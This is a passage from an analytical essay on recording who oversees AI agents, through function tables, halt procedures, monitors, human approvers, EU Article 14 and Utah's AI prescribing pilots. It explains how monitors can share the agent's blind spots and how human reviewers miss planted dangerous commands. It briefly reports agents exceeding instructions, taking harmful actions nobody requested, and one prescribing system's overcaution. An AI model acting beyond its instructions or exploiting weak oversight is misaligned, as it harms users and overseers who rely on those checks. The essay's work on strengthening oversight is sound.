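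The reply is that a table can be useful without predicting human performance. The rail grades don't predict how alert a driver will be, but transport authorities still use them to specify trains. Similarly, a table can show that nobody at a company has the job of restoring deleted records, which someone can confirm in an afternoon. The criticism would justify rejecting the table only if people treated it as a theory of how supervisors behave.

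Some of the people who tried levels also found them less handy than Kaber argues. According to a US aviation report that Jamieson and Skraaning quote, several airlines first adopted policies that ranked cockpit automation in fixed levels, but later dropped the levels because pilots can combine features such as the autopilot and the automatic throttle in ways that don't form a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did.

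Kaber acknowledged the main criticisms of levels of automation, including that they "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes", according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. A function table is meant to identify that responsibility.

### Who does what can change during the job

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed many military studies of levels of autonomy and recommended abandoning the levels. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), explains that one system can be at several levels at once, because a person may need to control some functions while a computer handles others. The board also found that levels focus designers on the computer rather than on how it works with its operator.

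The board's alternative was to allocate functions and responsibilities explicitly between people and computers. It noted that designers were already making these choices, often without examining how they would affect users or staffing costs. This is probably the best argument for having a function table.

The same advice is also an objection to a table with only one entry per function, because the board wanted the allocation to vary with the phase of a mission and with the people involved, from the operator of one vehicle to the commander of the whole mission. A coding agent might plan under close direction, edit files alone and then need a manager's approval for the release. A company that recorded a holder, a fallback and a time to act for each of twelve functions in each of three phases would have 12 × 3 × 3 = 108 entries to keep up to date.

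Nobody is going to fill in 108 entries carefully for every agent. A company could fill in one table for the agent's usual work and list only the entries that change in other phases. For the coding agent, that might mean three or four extra lines for the release. The objection is right that a single fixed table would mislead people, but listing the changes would fix that.

### Can a fixed list describe open-ended work?

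A metro train does much the same things every day on a closed track, but an agent might correct a spreadsheet and negotiate with a supplier on the same day. A list of the agent's tasks would therefore never be complete.

The rows of the agent table avoid some of this difficulty because they describe jobs that arise in almost any task, such as choosing an action or noticing a mistake. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) uses a similar table for science, which is among the most open-ended kinds of work. For each activity, the table records who does the work and who has authority over the decisions that follow. In the entry for AutoResearchClaw, a system that runs research projects, AI agents do the work and can move from one stage to the next by themselves, but a human researcher decides at designated checkpoints whether the project continues.

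Zheng, Pan and Lan separate doing from deciding because job titles can hide the difference. An agent called a "critic" may find a serious flaw in an experiment but lack the authority to stop it. They also argue that the right list of activities depends on the inquiry, and that the right amount of detail depends on what the analysis needs to show.

However, a general row can be accurate for one task and wrong for another. "Detect mistakes: user" may be true when an agent writes a letter for a lawyer but false when it writes encryption software for the same lawyer, who can't check the code. An agent may also take on the second task without anyone having planned for it.

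The objection limits what one table can cover. A table should list the kinds of task it applies to, much as a rail specification lists operating conditions, and a company should treat the table's entries as unknown for any other task. A table is therefore less useful for a general assistant than for an agent that only processes invoices.

### What does "stop" have to include?

A stopped train is usually safe, at least for a while, but stopping an agent partway can leave its work in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. Suppose a company asks an agent to move a million customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent starts two helper agents to share the work. Each of the three takes a batch of 10,000 records, copies it to the new database, converts the account balances to a new format and deletes the originals. The website stays open and looks up each customer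 in whichever database holds their record.

After 600,000 records, an engineer notices that the conversion has removed the minus sign from the balances of customers who owe money. The engineer halts the agent, and its output stops within seconds. The table below lists what the engineer still has to deal with.

| Still to deal with | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|
| Commands already running | The old database finishes deleting a batch |
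| Helper agents | Both continue with the same faulty conversion |
| Scheduled jobs | A job that the agent set up for 2 am deletes the whole old database |
| Half-finished batches | Some customers are in both databases, with different balances |
| Customers' activity | New payments change the wrong balances, which makes the repair harder |

If the engineer halts the agent at 1:30 am but overlooks the scheduled job, the job will still delete the old database at 2:00 am, including the 400,000 records that nobody had moved.

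Database transactions partly solve the problem of half-finished work. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the engineer cancels a transaction partway through, the database undoes it. But an ordinary transaction covers only one database, and this migration changes two. Cancelling a transaction also doesn't undo batches that the agents have already completed.

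Going back is also complicated. The company could restore the old database from last night's backup, which has the correct balances but none of today's payments. The new database has today's payments but lost the minus signs. The engineer needs both copies to work out what each customer owes, and someone has to decide whether to keep the website open in the meantime.

The engineer also has to choose when to halt the agents. Stopping all three immediately may leave three half-finished batches, but letting them finish could send up to 30,000 more records through the faulty conversion. A railway that lets a train with an unanswered alarm continue to the next station has made a similar choice in advance. This choice should also be made in advance, so that the engineer doesn't have to work it out from scratch at 1:30 in the morning.

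A better plan would have made the halt nearly harmless. The agents could copy the records without deleting anything, while the website kept using the old database. Once someone had checked the new database and copied across any recent changes, the company could switch the website over. Until then, an engineer could halt the agents at any moment and customers would still have a complete and correct database.

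Whether an agent has a safe state therefore depends partly on how people arrange its work. The Defense Science Board mentions military drones that automatically return to base when they lose communications. An aircraft can't stop where it is, so its designers have to plan something else for it to do.

The difference between trains and agents shows that the table's "stop the agent" row is too narrow. The table needs one row for halting the agent and everything it has started, and another for bringing the work to a safe state. Each row needs its own holder, fallback and time, because the on-call engineer who can halt the agent may have no access to the backups. A single autonomy level has no place for either row, so this is a reason to improve the table rather than go back to levels.

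### When the monitor has the same faults as the agent

A railway usually keeps protection separate from driving, but an agent's safeguard may be a second AI model that was trained on similar data and misreads the same situations. Writing "safeguard" in the table could make the two kinds of protection look equally dependable.

The chance that a dangerous command gets through is

P(agent issues it) × P(monitor misses it, given that the agent issued it)

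Suppose an agent issues one dangerous command in every 1,000, and tests on a general collection of dangerous commands show that the monitor misses one in 100. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, one command in 100,000 is dangerous and gets through. If the monitor misses half of this agent's dangerous commands, one in 2,000 is dangerous and gets through, fifty times as many. The monitor's test score would be the same in both cases.

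Railway safeguards aren't perfectly independent either. On the Kashii Line, the driving equipment does part of the protecting, and on the Kelana Jaya train, the backup computer failed along with the main one. Many of an agent's safeguards aren't AI models, so the bad reasoning that misled the agent won't affect them. For example, a database can be set to reject all deletions from the agent's account.

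Even so, the objection holds if the table only says that a safeguard exists. The table should also record what the safeguard shares with the agent, such as the model, the information it reads or the computer it runs on. A company could then test the monitor on its own agent's past mistakes instead of relying on a general score.

### Helper agents and new tools

The number of trains on a railway is known, but an agent can start fifty helpers. The table would then still list "user" for a function that the user could no longer perform.

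If each agent needs a person's attention r times an hour, and each occasion takes t hours, one person can look after n agents only if

n × r × t ≤ 1

If each agent makes six requests an hour and each request takes a minute to handle, one person can handle at most ten agents. That assumes evenly spaced requests and no breaks, so the realistic number is lower.

Jamieson and Skraaning ran into a version of this problem while planning highly automated nuclear plants. They had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with a single one that represented them all, and whether one operator or the whole crew should deal with them. They found no useful guidance in research on levels of automation.

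Zheng, Pan and Lan allow a group of agents to count as one participant when the differences between its members don't matter to the analysis. Helpers with the same permissions and safeguards could therefore share a table, but a helper that can send email when the others can't would need its own. The objection exposes a serious gap, because the table doesn't show how heavy each supervisor's workload is. The table should also give the number of agents each person supervises, which would be enough to fill that gap.

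Another problem is that the table may become wrong overnight if a company connects an agent to a new tool, such as its email system. Changes to a railway, such as a new level crossing, are easier to notice.

But the agent's autonomy level might not change, whereas going through the function table would at least lead people to ask the right questions, such as who authorizes an email, whether anything checks incoming messages for planted instructions, and who apologizes to a customer who receives the wrong email.

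A company could require someone to review the affected rows before anyone connects a tool. It could also fill in some entries automatically from the agent's settings, but not the entries about people, such as who would restore the records, and those are the most likely to go out of date. The objection is therefore a good reason to put a date on every table and to distrust an old one.

### How could anyone test a table against a level?

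Two people who classify the same agent should get the same answer, and the answer should help them see which controls the agent needs. Researchers could test both requirements by giving two groups of raters real descriptions of, say, 30 agents. One group would assign each agent a level, and the other would fill in a function table for each agent.

The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa:

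κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the raters agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 per cent of entries and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.6.

A fair comparison would report how often raters agree on each row. Counting only identical tables would be unfair because a table has more opportunities for disagreement than a single number. If two raters agreed on each of twelve rows 90 per cent of the time, and disagreements on different rows were unrelated, they would produce identical tables only 28 per cent of the time (0.9^12).

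Single levels can also be hard to apply consistently. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the car levels into a six-level scale for agents. One of its L1 examples is a grammar checker that changes nothing without the user's approval, but it later places grammar checkers that correct errors without asking at L1 too. It also says a guide dog shows disobedience at L2 when it refuses to cross a dangerous road and at L3 when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle, so two raters could easily disagree about which level a guide dog belongs to.

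The study of ten AutoGen applications described earlier partly tests whether raters agree when they score several attributes separately. They agreed least about the actions an agent can take, so splitting a judgment into parts, as a function table does, doesn't make every part easy. The raters didn't also assign a single level, so the study can't show which method they would have applied more consistently.

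A function table already lists some of the controls an agent needs, which makes it harder to test whether the classification reveals them. Someone who reads "undo damage: nobody" will recommend a backup, which proves little. A better test would use the classifications to predict something the raters hadn't seen. Researchers could run drills that halt agents partway through a task, as in the data migration, and measure how long each company takes to reach a safe state. Other participants, given only the level or only the table, would predict which companies would fail and why.

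The table should also be compared with a method that takes as much time. Filling it in takes longer than assigning a level, and people may spot problems simply because they have spent an hour thinking about the agent. Zheng, Pan and Lan point to work by Fan and colleagues that separates the benefits of collaboration from those of extra resources, and the same idea applies here. One group could assign a level and then spend the remaining time writing notes on the agent's risks. If those notes predicted the failed drills as well as the tables did, companies could keep the single number and add a page of notes.

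## Is a person who approves an agent's actions a safeguard or a reassurance?

In Manual mode, Claude Code's user is responsible for most of the twelve functions, mainly because the user approves the agent's actions. The railway cases suggest that such a user is a safeguard if at least one function depends on them and they can notice a fault and act on it in time.

Approval before an action solves most of this problem because the software waits, giving the user as long as they like to refuse. The attendant at Taichung had 12 seconds and a locked brake. Recognizing a bad request is still hard, and a reviewer who can't tell it from a good one only adds a delay. Someone who reviews actions afterwards may notice more because the results are visible, but can only limit the damage.

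### What is the human in the loop for?

A person who fails this test may still be there for a reason. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists nine roles for a person who takes part in an algorithm's decisions. The examples below apply these roles to AI agents.

| Role | What the person is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catching errors and bias | A developer refuses a command that would delete the wrong folder |
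| Resilience | Taking over or stopping the system when it fails | An on-call engineer halts a release |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons for a decision | A loan officer explains a refusal |
| Dignitary | Treating the people affected as people | A manager tells someone in person that they have lost their job |
| Accountability | Answering for the result | A physician signs a prescription |
| Stand-in | Showing that somebody has attended to human concerns | A company points to its reviewers when customers complain |
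| Friction | Slowing the process down | A manager has to confirm large payments |
| Warm body | Keeping a job for a human | A contract requires an operator |
| Interface | Helping people use the system | A clerk helps a customer deal with a booking agent |

The first two roles are safeguards if the person can perform them. Friction can be one too, if the delay gives somebody time to notice a problem. Most of the others concern legitimacy. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify which role they intend, because one person may not be able to fill several at once. For example, a reviewer who has to slow a process down will struggle if their employer judges them by how many cases they clear.

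In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator whose control is mostly nominal can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technical system. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447.

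Blame can also fall on people who made no decision. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers who use AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The bankers had to tell customers about loan decisions that an automated system had made. Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers answer for outcomes when the system has taken some or all of the authority to decide them. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common the problem is.

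A person who approves an agent's commands has the authority to refuse them, but may not know enough, or be alert enough, to use it.

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies then do harm, because they let governments justify adopting faulty algorithms by pointing to a check that doesn't work. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. That standard is demanding, but it is fair to apply it to anyone who lists a person as a safeguard.

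### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act has a rule on human oversight, Article 14, for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
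- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, organizations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

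Article 14's requirements cover much of the railway test. They are again weakest on whether the overseer notices errors, since being aware of automation bias doesn't keep anyone alert through 200 approvals. The article sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, though a regulator could use the word "effectively" to ask how many they do catch.

Under the 2024 Act, the rules for most high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A company planning around these dates should check the Act as amended. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk category.

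### Do people notice dangerous requests?

Much of the published evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the findings. Its February 2026 study of how people use its products, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, was based on millions of interactions, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

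The study found that people let the agent do more without asking as they got used to it. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20 per cent of the time, while those with 750 or more did so more than 40 per cent of the time. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5 per cent after about ten sessions to around 9 per cent for experienced users.

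One explanation is that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching the whole job. That could be better supervision, but the interruption rate doesn't prove it. A user who reviews each command can refuse the bad ones and seldom needs to interrupt. Once that user turns on automatic approval, interrupting becomes the main way to object.

Anthropic later reported that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from its earlier figure of 93 per cent. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed. They are evidently willing to say no when they have a view on what is being asked, though rejecting a plan may only mean they wanted a different feature.

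To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode.

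| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

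The table also shows that the testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands (89.6 per cent) instead of the classifier's 937 (89.0 per cent). The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed. This suggests that people and the classifier find some of the same commands hard to judge, although the 5 per cent figure comes from only six commands.

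The experiment probably understates how well people catch dangerous commands at work. The testers were not using their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. They also knew less about what a normal command looks like in that project. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

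Anthropic also used an AI model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

The classifier is still no substitute for a careful person. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions, the classifier missed 17 per cent, or about nine. Anthropic conceded that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

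### Inattention or sound requests?

An approval rate of 97 per cent could equally come from a careful reviewer or a careless one. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A careful reviewer refuses nine of the ten, a careless one refuses one, and both approve every safe request. Their approval rates are 99.1 and 99.9 per cent. That difference would be easy to miss on a dashboard, although the careless reviewer approves nine times as many dangerous requests.

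The most direct way to tell a safeguard from a reassurance is to plant dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, and count how many the reviewer refuses. Airports do something similar when they add fake images of weapons to baggage scans. A company could test its own staff this way with its own agent at little cost, as long as approving a planted request has no effect. Staff who know about the tests may pay more attention, which is useful, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while the tests continue.

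A company can also check its existing records for signs that reviewers are reading the requests. If they are, they should take longer over a command that deletes a database than over one that lists files, and refuse it more often. If they approve both within a second, they are probably not reading them. A fall in refusals during the day suggests fatigue, unless the agent's riskier requests come in the morning.

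Another check is to give a sample of approved requests to a second reviewer who doesn't know what the first one decided. This can reveal bad requests that the first reviewer approved, which is the mistake a careless reviewer makes.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. The service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review).

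Patients answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face. The system then chooses from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. It may not prescribe pills, and it must block or hand over certain patients, including anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. The state calls these rules "hard stops".

The press and official accounts of the three stages differ. The press account below comes from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and the official account comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

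| Stage | Press version | State's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription |
| 2 | The system prescribes for about 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily | Physicians review decisions weekly |
| 3 | A physician reviews a sample each week | Physicians audit at least 10 per cent each month, and every reported adverse event or disagreement |

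The bigger difference is that the press version moves the pilot from one stage to the next by number of patients, while the state's version lets a company advance only if it meets benchmarks. Before the first stage can end, physicians must have agreed with the system at least 95 per cent of the time over hundreds of cases, with no missed hard stops.

#### Stage 1: approval beforehand

The physician in the first stage is a safeguard by the railway test, as long as they read what they approve. No prescription reaches a pharmacy without their approval, and acne treatment can wait a few hours. They may still miss anything the system failed to ask the patient about.

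A hundred patients is a small test of the system. If physicians find no serious errors in n cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. That is 3 per cent for 100 cases and 0.6 per cent for 500. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the first hundred patients were "really critically important", but added that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases. The first stage can show that the service works with live patients and has no gross faults, but it can't rule out rare faults.

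Human approval also reassures regulators, as an earlier pilot showed. Since January 2026, Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions in Utah. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of this only after the service had started, and in April it urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

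That was a reasonable answer for the first phase, when the physicians could stop a bad renewal. It doesn't help with the later phases, when they will no longer approve each renewal.

#### What does agreement between physicians and the AI measure?

Doctronic's results for the first five months show that a high agreement rate is hard to interpret. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations and asked for more information on the other 9 per cent.

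These physicians evidently did not approve everything unread. But they worked for Doctronic, and a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had not approved the renewal. The second usually overruled the first, so in 97 per cent of cases at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. As Fierce Healthcare describes it, this procedure can raise the agreement rate but never lower it, because no second physician was there to object if the first wrongly approved a renewal. The state has begun an independent review, which could find such mistakes if it includes the approvals.

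The system passed the remaining 28 per cent of cases to a physician. In 31 per cent of these, the physician thought the system had been too cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Caution has a downside for the company every time, while a wrongly approved renewal may not come to light for months, so the feedback pushes the system towards approving more. State officials seem aware of this. In a comment quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, they welcomed the overcaution and said they were in no hurry to reduce it.

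The American College of Physicians (2026) told the licensing board that agreement rates alone don't establish that a system is safe to use independently. It wants evaluations to check whether the system misses clinically important problems, and warns that physicians may trust its recommendations too much. Having physicians write down their own decision before seeing the system's could reduce that risk, and would make agreement much better evidence. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations, but that figure depends heavily on whether they had seen the recommendation first.

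(The thresholds also vary. A third company, Legion, renews psychiatric prescriptions and needs more than 98 per cent agreement over its first 250 requests, then more than 99 per cent over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Nolla's lower threshold may reflect the lower risk of acne creams, although starting a treatment calls for more judgment than renewing one.)

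#### Stages 2 and 3: review afterwards

In the second stage, the physician can no longer prevent a bad prescription, only contact the patient and correct it afterward. Whether this is good enough depends on whether they find the mistake before it does serious harm. A physician who reviews decisions daily might take a day to find it, and one who reviews them weekly might take a week. Either delay is probably tolerable for a cream that irritates the skin, but not for a drug that could seriously harm someone with the first dose, which is a good reason to keep such drugs out of the pilot.

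The third stage protects future patients more than present ones. If physicians check a random 10 per cent of prescriptions, any one bad prescription has a 90 per cent chance of going unchecked. The chance of finding at least one of k bad prescriptions is 1 − 0.9^k, which is 41 per cent for five and about 90 per cent for 22. The audit is therefore likely to miss a fault unless it affects many prescriptions.

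The company must report a critical system failure or severe adverse event within 24 hours, and all prescriptions then go back to full physician review. This fallback works only if somebody notices the event and enough physicians are available to take over.

#### Whose name is on the prescription?

A licensed physician is the official prescriber at every stage. In the third stage, most prescriptions will carry the name of a physician who may never have looked at them. The name is there to give the prescription legitimacy. For a prescription outside the sample, the physician fails the railway test, because the system would have sent the same prescription to the same pharmacy without the physician.

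For refills, the state says that a physician approves a prescription either directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the AI. The physicians may still have done something useful earlier, because deciding in advance which patients the system may treat, and with what, is a safety function. The signature, however, suggests that a physician reviewed the individual prescription.

The signature could make the physician a crumple zone, but Utah has acted to reduce this risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the system's outputs cause. The state also requires companies to insure themselves against claims for such harm or set aside the means to pay them.

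Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts haven't worked out how to divide the blame between company and physician, mostly because nobody has asked them to (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026). Sara Gerke, also a law professor, questions whether federal law allows an AI tool to prescribe at all or reserves prescribing for licensed humans. If only humans can prescribe, the named physician may be meeting a legal requirement as well as reassuring patients.

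### Should anyone be there for legitimacy alone?

Consent is a good reason to keep a person who approves an agent's actions. Some patients will accept a prescription from a machine only if a physician is involved, just as some passengers board an automatic train more willingly when an attendant is on it. Respecting that preference doesn't require proof that the physician improves the prescription. But consent depends on an accurate description of what the physician does. If the physician only audits prescriptions once a month, a patient who agreed because they thought a physician checked every one has not consented to the actual arrangement.

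Dignity matters most when a decision goes against someone. A person who has lost a job or been refused a loan may reasonably want another person to hear their side, and a faster or more accurate machine doesn't give them that. People can feel the same way in ordinary office work. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer, Kai, uses auto mode for all of his own coding but goes back to checking each item when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. His colleagues presumably expect comments under his name to be his own.

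A dignitary role is hollow, though, if the person can only read out the machine's answer. The bankers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had to explain decisions the system had made. Someone who can reopen the case has a real function and is more useful to the customer.

The accountability argument is more mixed. People who are harmed need someone to complain to, and a physician whose license is at stake has a strong reason to reject a careless protocol, which can make the system safer even if the physician never reads a prescription. But the company chose the system, profits from it and can usually pay more, so it is a better party to hold liable. Naming an individual as well makes sense only if they can refuse to take part and can see how the system is performing.

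Another argument against the role is that routine approvals take up time physicians could spend with patients, and Utah allowed these pilots partly because it is short of clinicians. The time spent on approvals is easier to justify while they still produce evidence about the system than once they are a formality.

The most serious objection is false assurance. If "user" already fills the entry for authorizing irreversible actions, a company may see no need for a backup or a technical block. In Anthropic's experiment, that user would have let through about 86 per cent of the dangerous commands. Listing a safeguard that exists mostly in name can therefore be worse than leaving the entry empty, because someone who sees an empty entry is likely to fill it.

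Keeping a person for legitimacy alone seems defensible if the people affected know what that person does and doesn't do, and if no safety function depends on that person. It is much harder to defend when a company also counts the same person as a safeguard or leaves them to take the blame.

### How could a function table record this role?

A function table could list these people below its twelve rows and say why they are there. Anyone listed in the rows would need some evidence that they can do the job, such as how often they catch planted requests. The proposed entries below apply this to two physicians in the Utah pilot.

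| Entry | Approving physician, stage 1 | Named physician, stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Authorizes each prescription | None for most individual prescriptions |
| What they see | Every case, before the prescription goes out | Cases in the audit, and those that the system or a patient refers |
| Can they prevent a mistake? | Yes, by refusing | No, unless the system refers the case first |
| Evidence needed | Catch rate for planted errors | Whether audits find known errors |
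| Reason for the role | Safety, and evidence for the regulator | Law, accountability and patients' confidence |
| Who is liable | The company, and perhaps the physician | The company, and perhaps the physician |
| What would end the role | Meeting the state's benchmarks | A change in licensing law, or patients' acceptance of prescriptions without a physician's name |

The first physician belongs in the twelve rows, and the second underneath them. If the second physician also takes referred cases, that duty goes in the fallback column, with a time to act. The last entry matters because without it a legitimacy role can continue after the reasons for it are gone, as the New York conductors' role might if their bill becomes law.

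The company could tell patients much the same thing in two sentences: "A computer chose this treatment. A physician approved the rules it follows, and physicians check about one in ten prescriptions afterwards." Some patients might then decide to see a doctor instead. Without this notice, they would have relied on a check that nobody was making.
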